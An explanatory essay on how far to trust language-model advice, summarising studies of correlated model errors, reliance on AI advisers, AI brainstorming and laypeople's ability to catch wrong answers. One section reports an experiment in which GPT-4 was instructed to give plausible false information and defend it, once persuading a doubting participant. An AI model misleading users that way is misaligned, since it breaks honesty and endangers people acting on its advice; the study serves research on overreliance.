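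Suppose a claim starts with even odds of being true, and each source is right 80% of the time. One source asserting the claim raises the odds to 4 to 1, and four independent sources that agree raise them to 256 to 1. Four matching answers from one model fall between the two. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared two models' answers to trivia questions with three further answers from the same model. All three further answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, or about 35% of errors overall. Assuming a model repeats a right answer all three times in 90% of cases, full agreement raises the odds from 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 errors, but the gain is clearly much smaller than three more independent sources would provide.

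Asking a language model the same question several times can help expose guesses. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) explains that answers with good support in the training data tend to cluster, while guesses scatter. It cites work in which using the most common answer from several attempts raised scores on reasoning tests by up to 18 points. Repetition does not expose a systematic mistake, because every answer comes from the same model and contains the same mistake.

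Asking different models helps more, but less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. Having a second model approve a spill procedure is therefore a weaker check than an independent review.

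In the Colombian test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, but it does help someone who does not know which model is best. With unrelated errors, 15 models of average accuracy would have reached about 98%. Unanimous answers were more reliable. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time. The models were unanimous on fewer than a third of the questions, probably the easy ones. Some of the shared errors occurred because a few questions depended on a document that the models had not received.

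Human experts also make related errors. Goldman notes that two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person. But the manager can ask two chemists where they trained and whether either has tested the substance. Developers seldom publish full details of their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much two models' training data overlaps.

### The case for asking a model anyway

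Much of this criticism compares a model with a good expert, but many people cannot afford an expert or reach one late at night. Their alternatives are a colleague's guess, a forum thread or nothing. Manrique and colleagues cite a blinded study in which sixteen US law professors rated short answers by models and by other professors, and preferred the models'. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has a map of language and no independent connection to the world. This argument has held up poorly as a prediction about accuracy. Magnus's examples come from 2023, and a model has since helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

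A model also has practical advantages over a consultant. The manager can ask it to define every term, explain the same step several ways and argue against its own advice, without paying by the hour or feeling foolish. Many people would stop questioning a consultant sooner, and might miss a misunderstanding that another question would have revealed. Goldman's tests are also hard to apply to people. A manager who can't judge chemistry may not know which chemistry qualification matters, and seldom has a record of a consultant's past mistakes.

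Magnus asks why anyone who plans to check traditional sources should consult a chatbot. One reason is that the manager can learn from its output what to look up. Someone who has never heard of water-reactive chemicals will not search for them, but will find the right line of the data sheet much faster after reading about the danger in a chatbot's answer.

### Which source people follow

Whether people give each source the weight it deserves is a question for experiments. Most use the before-and-after procedure behind RAIR and RSR, known as the *judge–advisor* design because the person who receives the advice (the judge) makes the final decision. When the answers are numbers, researchers measure reliance by the *weight of advice*:

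weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a judge first estimates 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 60, the judge has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it.

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised 2026) used this design with students at the University of Osaka. Each student read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. An early language model, GPT-2, had written the rest. The main experiment had 87 participants, and further sessions in 2025 had 133. An accuracy of 0.72 in the table means the advice was 28 percentage points off on average. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.603.

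| Adviser | Sessions | Participants | Weight of advice | Accuracy of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 2023–24 | 45 | 0.592 | 0.721 |
| Fellow students | 2023–24 | 42 | 0.326 | 0.719 |
| Linguistic experts | 2025 | 44 | 0.551 | 0.692 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 2025 | 42 | 0.505 | 0.722 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 47 | 0.322 | 0.716 |

The students gave ChatGPT nearly twice the weight they gave one another, for advice of almost the same quality. Their own first answers were about as accurate, at 0.70 to 0.71 in the main experiment. If two equally good estimates have unrelated errors, the best policy is to split the difference. By that standard the students relied slightly too much on ChatGPT in the main experiment, but their larger mistake was ignoring their peers. In 2025 they gave the most weight to the linguists, whose advice was the least accurate. (The linguists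 had no payment for accuracy, unlike the students, so the figure may understate their ability.)

The students may have expected a language model to be good at recognising machine-written text. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) ran an experiment not tied to any field, in which participants' pay depended on their decisions. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often led to worse outcomes for them and for others affected by their choices.

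People prefer advice from machines in some studies but not in others. Fu and Hanaki review a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people were more likely to use advice labelled as AI than identical advice labelled as human. But Zheng and colleagues found no such general preference in 2025, and Larkin and colleagues found in 2022 that people changed their decisions more for human experts than for AI in medicine and finance.

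People also carry their opinion of a model from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Across 7,200 trials, participants chose whether to accept the assistant's output or act on their own. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes.

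Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task. Carrying some expectations from one task to the next seems reasonable, though, because the rankings of models matched closely across the two formats in the Colombian test. The risk arises when users also adjust those expectations slowly. A manager who has spent a year getting flawless emails from a model will probably expect too much of the first spill procedure it writes, and will have to see many errors before correcting that expectation.

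### Habits that carry over

Several habits for dealing with an unreliable person work equally well with a model. The manager can ask what a claim is based on and look it up, test the source with questions that have known answers, and get a second opinion from a source that does not share the first one's mistakes. For step four, the manager can get that second opinion by checking the supplier's data sheet or phoning the supplier, rather than asking the model the same question again.

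Habits based on reading people are less useful with a language model. A person who is bluffing may hesitate, change the subject or fall awkwardly silent, but a model's wrong answer may show none of these signs. A confident "yes, I've checked" deserves little weight unless the model shows what it consulted. People can reasonably assume that someone would have complained by now about bad advice on a busy forum, but the manager can't assume this about a model's advice.

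Some checks that would be rude or impractical with a person are easy with a model. The manager can start a new conversation without hinting at the answer they hope for, ask for the best case against the advice, or ask models from three companies the same question and investigate wherever their answers differ.

Magnus doubts that using chatbots only for brainstorming avoids the problem. People who edit their own rough drafts know which lines are guesses, but a chatbot's draft does not reliably mark them. This is a good objection to tidying a model's draft into a procedure. It applies much less to the list of thirty hazards, because the manager does not have to believe any of them. If the list mentions acid stored above bleach, the manager can check the shelf.

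## Experiments on models as a source of ideas

Alex Osborn, the American advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, told people to produce as many ideas as they could and leave criticism until later. He thought that quantity would lead to quality, and that people would hold back less if nobody was judging them. But people generally produce fewer ideas in a group than when working separately, largely because each has to wait while someone else is talking. A model avoids this delay and can write a hundred ideas in minutes. A long list can be useful even when most of it is poor.

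Judging ideas later is harder, because it works only if someone can tell the good ones from the bad, and an idea that reads well may fail when someone tries it.

### From proposal to finished project

Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang of Stanford University have tested both stages. They first asked experts in natural language processing, the field that studies language models, to rate research proposals without knowing who or what had written them. The experts scored an AI agent's proposals higher for novelty than those of human researchers (5.64 versus 4.84 out of 10), according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

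In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out some of these ideas. Nineteen of the ideas came from human experts and 24 from the agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, so nobody could pick the most promising idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

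| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but ended up lower on all four. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which is the study's firmest result. It is less clear that the human ideas were better in the end. When Si and colleagues used one average score per idea, the final differences were small enough to be chance. Counting all 181 reviews separately put the human ideas significantly ahead on everything except novelty, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about whether human ideas are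 better.

The researchers' changes to the ideas explain little of the fall. They made about three changes per project to both kinds of idea, all to experimental details. The model tended to propose overly expensive studies, such as recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate a system's answers. In six projects the researchers replaced human raters with automatic scoring, and at least one reviewer gave a lower score because of this. But the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six projects.

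The main reason seems to be that proposals gave reviewers no results to judge. Reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work, and one wrote that it would be exciting if the experiments showed a significant improvement. When they read a finished paper, they could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or had not been tested against a strong competitor. The way the agent chose its ideas may also have contributed. It generated about 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament, and choosing proposals by how they read favours those that sound better than they are.

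This makes it hard to judge a model's list by reading it. On most measures, scores before the work only weakly predicted scores after it, and the model's most exciting proposals tended to become less exciting projects. Experts also disagree with one another. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed novelty ratings for 98 proposals from the first study and estimated the correlation between groups of reviewers at 0.415, with a wide margin of error.

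Using another model as the judge introduces its own bias. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave slightly higher scores to proposals by people working with AI than to proposals by people working together, while a human panel scored the two the same.

### What newer models have changed

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human researchers and a 2026 model. The closest follow-up is *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), in which models carried out their own ideas. It tested 50 ideas each from Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On a reinforcement learning task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's best idea reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting method. On a task that involved training a small language model, Claude 4.5 Opus's best idea lowered the error measure only slightly, from 3.255 to 3.237.

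These results are for the best of 50 attempts, whereas Si and colleagues compared averages. The best of 50 is more relevant to brainstorming if trying all 50 takes little time and money. Here a computer could score every attempt, so nobody had to guess which would work.

Newer models write better proposals. Claude Opus 5 scored 7.14 on *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific ideas, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 4.37. But the benchmark cannot measure whether the newer models' ideas would still be better once carried out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from six models with human papers, and the proposals' overall rating was 11 points lower. The gap was widest in execution, especially for proposals unlike anything people had written, which scored 15 points lower than the papers. Reviewers also flagged 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so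 suspicion may have affected some of the scores.

### Better products, with mixed results on novelty

Research proposals are an unusually hard test. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary task, thinking of a product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. They compared 200 ideas that business students produced for a course in 2021, before chatbots were common, with 200 that GPT-4 produced in 2023. Half of GPT-4's ideas came from the request alone and half from a request that included six successful examples. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product and, in a separate survey, how novel it was. The scores run from 0% ("definitely would not purchase" or "not at all novel") to 100%.

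| Source | Purchase intent | Novelty | Ideas in the top 40 for purchase intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (200 ideas) | 40.4% | 40.6% | 5 |
| GPT-4, request alone (100 ideas) | 46.4% | 36.7% | 15 |
| GPT-4, with examples (100 ideas) | 49.3% | 36.1% | 20 |

The last column matters most for brainstorming, because a company will develop only the best few ideas. GPT-4 supplied 35 of the top 40. More persuasive wording does not seem to explain this, since raters were no keener on the students' ideas after a model had rewritten them in its own style. GPT-4's ideas were only slightly less novel, and it produced as many ideas as the students did that were above the median for both novelty and purchase intent. However, nobody built the products, so the raters' stated intent to buy is untested, as is a reviewer's enthusiasm for a proposal.

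Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, found the opposite on novelty. They asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for everyday products such as a backpack or a sofa. Half the requests started from an unmet need, and the rest supplied a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus. One model rewrote all 2,800 ideas in a common style, and 1,002 people took part in rating them. The raters judged the models' ideas more original, more useful and more worthy of investment, and the human ideas more feasible. Across all the ideas, originality and feasibility had a strong negative correlation (−0.74).

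Several differences could explain the conflict over novelty. Liu and colleagues compared newer models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, with paid online participants, while Terwiesch and colleagues compared the first version of GPT-4 with students on a product design course. The choice of model matters. With a random source of inspiration, o3 scored 3.83 out of 5 for originality, while Llama 3.3 scored 3.02, which was not reliably above the human average of 2.93.

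The prompt also affected originality, but differently for people and models. A random source raised the originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. It gave the models no overall benefit, and helped the two best models only when the source was remote from the product. Random sources also led to the strangest human ideas, which scored slightly higher for originality than the models' most original ones but were often useless. A pickle-inspired desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

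*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies, mostly of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and found no significant difference in creativity between AI and people. People working with AI did somewhat better than people without it, but their ideas were much more alike, which was the largest effect in the analysis.

### A hundred ideas that resemble one another

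Similarity between ideas is easy to miss because each idea may look good by itself. Terwiesch and colleagues measured it by converting each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how similar each pair was. They defined diversity as 1 minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more varied ideas.

| Source of the product ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
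| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, writing as a series of random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 of March 2023, plain request | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

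Some of these results are counterintuitive. Asking GPT-4o for bolder ideas made its ideas more alike, because it kept adding the same supposedly bold features, such as scents. Starting a new session for each idea was the worst method, probably because the model repeated common ideas when it could not see its earlier suggestions. The reasoning model o3-mini, one of the newest tested, kept proposing desk organisers. Pooling ideas from several companies' models worked about as well as asking the students for ideas, even though different models often make the same mistakes on factual questions.

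A longer list also helps. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased GPT-4o's list from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance between a student's idea and the model's nearest idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. The student idea that was hardest to match was still 0.711 away from the model's nearest idea. More output from the same model would therefore probably have covered most of the students' ideas, but not all of them.

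The newest model in that comparison dates from February 2025. Later work suggests the problem has shrunk but not gone away. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, found that the 2026 versions of four model families gave slightly more varied research ideas than the 2025 versions when given only a topic. In *IdeaTaste*, no group of AI agents reached the human level of diversity.

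Wang and colleagues also tested how background reading affects a model's ideas. Across 45,000 research ideas, those generated from a single set of eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than those generated without papers. Usually only one or two of the eight papers had much influence. But with four of the five ways of choosing papers, pooling ideas from different sets made the collection 10.2% to 18.1% more varied than using no papers. A manager who wants a wide range of ideas should therefore give the model a different batch of accident reports each time instead of asking repeatedly about the same batch.

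### Whether a person and a model do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments compared several conditions, which gave 370 effects in total. The researchers expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

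People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). In one of the experiments, an AI system working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone managed 55%, and people using the system's predictions managed 69%. The predictions helped, but people would have done better to accept all of them. In a test on pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the system scored 73%, and together they reached 90%.

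Malone's suggested explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. The overall figures are consistent with this, since combinations gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. The baseline is demanding, though, because it assumes the user already knows whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

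The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss on decisions, where people chose from fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and an apparent gain on creating something open-ended, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not, and it was based on only 34 effects, about a tenth of the total. Most of the systems were also older kinds of AI that did not generate text or images, so the result is only weak evidence about today's models.

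The same team's later and much larger analysis, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and was carried out mostly by AI agents. As of October 26, 2026, it included 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People using AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 effects that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Better models have therefore not removed this shortfall. On creative tasks, people alone and AI alone performed about equally well, which leaves more room for each to add something.

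Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the experiments were not designed to test this and other differences between the experiments could explain it. The pattern fits the result from Terwiesch and colleagues, in which students identified the problems and GPT-4o proposed solutions. Choosing from a list is itself a decision, and people tend to do worse on decisions when the AI is stronger than they are. The manager of the chemical store can contribute most by supplying information the model has no access to, such as where the drains are and which door sticks.

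### When the list decides what people consider

The main danger of brainstorming with AI is that its list of suggestions limits what people think about. Someone who has read thirty hazards will find it harder to think of a thirty-first. Psychologists call the pull of an early suggestion *anchoring*, and designers call the same kind of narrowing *fixation*. Discarding every bad item does not help, because the harm comes from the ideas that never occur to anyone.

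Seeing other people's ideas could make work less original long before language models existed. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes research on design contests. When entrants could see the leading submissions, their work was on average better but much less original than in contests where they could not. People who read a model's list of ideas before thinking for themselves face a similar tradeoff.

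Experiments with AI have found the same narrowing. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which people developed visual designs with the image generator Midjourney. Their designs were less varied and less original than those of people who used an image search or no help, and often copied elements from the generated pictures. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote an idea and then refined it with a model. The range of ideas narrowed both when the model led the conversation and when it offered suggestions.

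A model's early ideas also influence its later ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a list of fitness products that begins with a device for tracking progress, where later ideas tend to involve tracking progress too. One remedy is to ask for short titles first, have the model change any that are too similar, and then ask for details. When Terwiesch and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, diversity rose only from 0.679 to 0.698.

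For people, the obvious remedy is to think before using AI. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to come up with arguments for a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

| Measure | GPT-4 from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with GPT-4's ideas (higher means more) | 0.899 | 0.648 |
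| Average number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Average time on the task | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |

The drop in overlap was statistically significant, and the rise in the number of ideas narrowly missed significance. People who thought first also felt more confident of their creativity and more responsible for the result. But the ideas within each person's list were no more varied. The design itself explains some of the drop in overlap, because people cannot copy suggestions they have not seen. Qin and colleagues did not rate the quality of the ideas, so the experiment does not show that thinking first leads to better ideas.

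It does show that thinking first, which took about two minutes, preserves ideas that are independent of the model's. This matters more for hazards than for products, because missing a good product loses only an opportunity. The manager should walk round the store and write a list before asking the model for one. A worry about the sticking door is then on paper before thirty fluent suggestions can distract the manager from it. If the model names something new, the manager can go and look at it.

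## Experiments on ordinary users judging model advice

A manager who receives a chemical spill procedure from a model has to decide whether to believe it, and is usually worse at chemistry than the model. Researchers have put members of the public in a similar position by showing them a mix of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they follow. They have also tried to improve people's choices with warnings, sources and enforced pauses. Most of these experiments used models from 2024, and the researchers often made half of the answers wrong on purpose. The results therefore show how well people can recognize a model's wrong answers, but they are weak evidence of how often current models give them.

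### Warnings make people warier

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered each question before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw the plain advice, a second saw it with a disclaimer that they should verify it, and a third saw it with GPT-4o's least certain words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth group saw GPT-4o's reasoning without its final answer and had to work that out themselves.

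The table covers the LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. Someone who could not tell good advice from bad would have a ratio of 1.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

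(The third column includes cases in which the person and the model gave different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues count these in their version of RSR, but Schemmer and colleagues' version leaves them out.)

Highlighting the uncertain words and leaving out the answer each significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People also followed less of the right advice, although that drop could be due to chance. They seem to have become warier of the model in general, rather than better at spotting its mistakes. If these estimates are accurate, highlighting would reduce the total number of right answers once the model was right in more than about 56% of disagreements, which is likely with a current model.

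Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, so one positive result (p = 0.04) is weak evidence. They also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

Every participant answered the question alone before seeing any advice, but those given plain advice still followed it in 56% of the disagreements where it was wrong. Accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1% with advice, but would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. Participants' confidence was not a useful guide on these questions, because it rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

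### Sources help if people open them

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these two features separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong.

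| What came with Theta's answer | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases, though people with links alone still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Which version works best depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, links alone gave the highest average accuracy, at 52.6%. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, an explanation with links would have done best, at 74.2% compared with 69.2% for links alone. For a safety procedure, though, the last column matters more.

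A model's clear explanation of why an answer is right may have little to do with how the model arrived at it, and a reader can judge only how coherent the explanation seems. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this apparent coherence plausibility and distinguishes it from faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and some said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. The links in this experiment also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links do not always do.

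Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but people still usually accepted answers they could have rejected without outside knowledge.

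People look at evidence much more often when it is already in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review verdicts from a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy used to build it. For each claim, participants could open two pieces of evidence on the same screen, and then either used the verdict or asked for more research. Almost two thirds opened both pieces for every claim, and only three people opened none.

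These participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 2. This looks much better than the results with plain advice on the LSAT, but the tasks were different, and asking for more research is easier than committing to another answer. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped. Adding a written explanation did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, but it reduced the share of people who opened all the evidence, from 83% in the group without explanations to 55% and 57% in the two groups with them.

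Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of quality. They tended to trust evidence with statistics, although a made-up figure looks the same as a real one. For the spill procedure, it would therefore make sense to put the relevant line of the supplier's data sheet, with the supplier's name, beside step four.

### Finding errors in a plan

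Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to reviewing a written procedure. They asked 214 people to review plans in which an AI system listed the steps it would follow to produce a document. GPT-4o wrote the plans and drafts based on them, and the researchers had it include errors in three of the five.

| Writing task | Error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Library notice (warm-up) | None |
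| Analysis of product reviews | A wrong step |
| Persuasive essay | None |
| Rewriting of council meeting minutes | A missing step |
| News summary | Irrelevant steps |

Each error in the plan carried through to the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed any exercise assigned to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. Ghosh and colleagues recorded overreliance when a participant accepted faulty work in the feedback.

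The exercises were *cognitive forcing functions*, tasks that make people stop and think before they can continue. In the "assumptions" exercise, participants picked a step the AI had proposed and identified the assumptions behind it, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. In the "what if" exercise, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

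Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference between them was statistically significant. But neither group differed significantly from the people who did no exercise. The result shows that the assumptions exercise worked better than the what-if exercise, but not that either worked better than no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore goes further than this comparison allows.

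The results are also uncertain because a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed the order of the groups. It put accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both exercises, 52% for no exercise and 58% for what-if. This analysis most likely counted wrong judgements instead of right ones, in which case accuracy would be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, in the same order as the main results. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent but do not explain the reversal.

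Participants were poor judges of what worked. They rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone, but the group that did both did not rely on faulty work significantly less than the group that did no exercise.

In separate interviews with 12 people, the assumptions exercise did give some reviewers a place to start. One had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it but, when asked about assumptions, noticed that a step seemed to rely on information the task had not supplied. The same question might help the manager see that step four assumes the substance is safe to mix with water.

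The exercise would probably not reveal that the procedure omits clearing the building. Both exercises begin with a written step, so neither directs attention to a missing step. Ghosh and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare types of error, and it cannot show whether people found the missing step harder to spot than the wrong one. A question such as "What must have happened before step one?" might work better for omissions, but they did not test a question of this kind.

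### What people do when they miss errors

Participants in these experiments could not discuss the advice with the model. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 77 people do so while software recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing. They ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give plausible false information and defend it. For example, it recommended matches for the moon and invented admission prices for the trip.

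In the trip task, people who kept more of the errors typically pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited it. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes corrected the text. In the summary and trip tasks, people who read the task carefully at the start tended to overrely less on the model. In the survival task, people who relied less on the model read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves, while those who relied more went back to it for each item.

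Some of the people who relied heavily on the model had doubts. They paused, then questioned it, in one case asking, "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant argued with it and reported that "it convinced me". These people needed to check their doubts against another source.

The links between behaviour and errors are correlations, and the last pattern came from only nine people. Participants had 15 minutes per task, so some may have pasted text because they were short of time. Liu and colleagues suggest that software could still respond to such behaviour, for example by highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes a long passage.

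Another approach is for the assistant to intervene only when the user's trust in it is very high or very low. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments on this approach with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Giving reasons for the advice when trust was low, and reasons against it when trust was high, reduced inappropriate reliance (both overreliance and underreliance) by up to 38%. Forced pauses when trust was high also reduced overreliance.

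This method is practical because it works without identifying which of the assistant's answers are wrong. But for the same reason, the assistant will sometimes argue against a right answer because the user trusts it. Trust also predicts behaviour only roughly. In the fact-checking experiment, differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants used the model's verdicts.

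### Medical advice and lost information

A model that can answer a question correctly can still fail to help the person asking. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

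| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had received the full scenario when tested alone, but people often left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the first message contained only part of the relevant information. A doctor would normally ask for the rest, but the models did not reliably do so.

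The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, usually among other suggestions, but people often left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not show that they do. Conversations with simulated patients also did not predict the problems real people had. The models were much worse at choosing an action than at naming a condition, even when given all the facts, so someone who correctly accepts a model's diagnosis could still be harmed by following its advice on what to do next.

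The manager of the chemical store could likewise forget to mention a floor drain. Asking the model "What do you need to know about the building before you answer?" is a sensible precaution, although the Oxford study did not test it.

### What a layperson can check

These experiments suggest dividing the review of a plan according to the knowledge each check requires. For the spill procedure, the division might look like this:

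| Part of the review | What the manager can check | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Whether the data sheet exists and forbids water | Whether its advice still applies if two chemicals mix |
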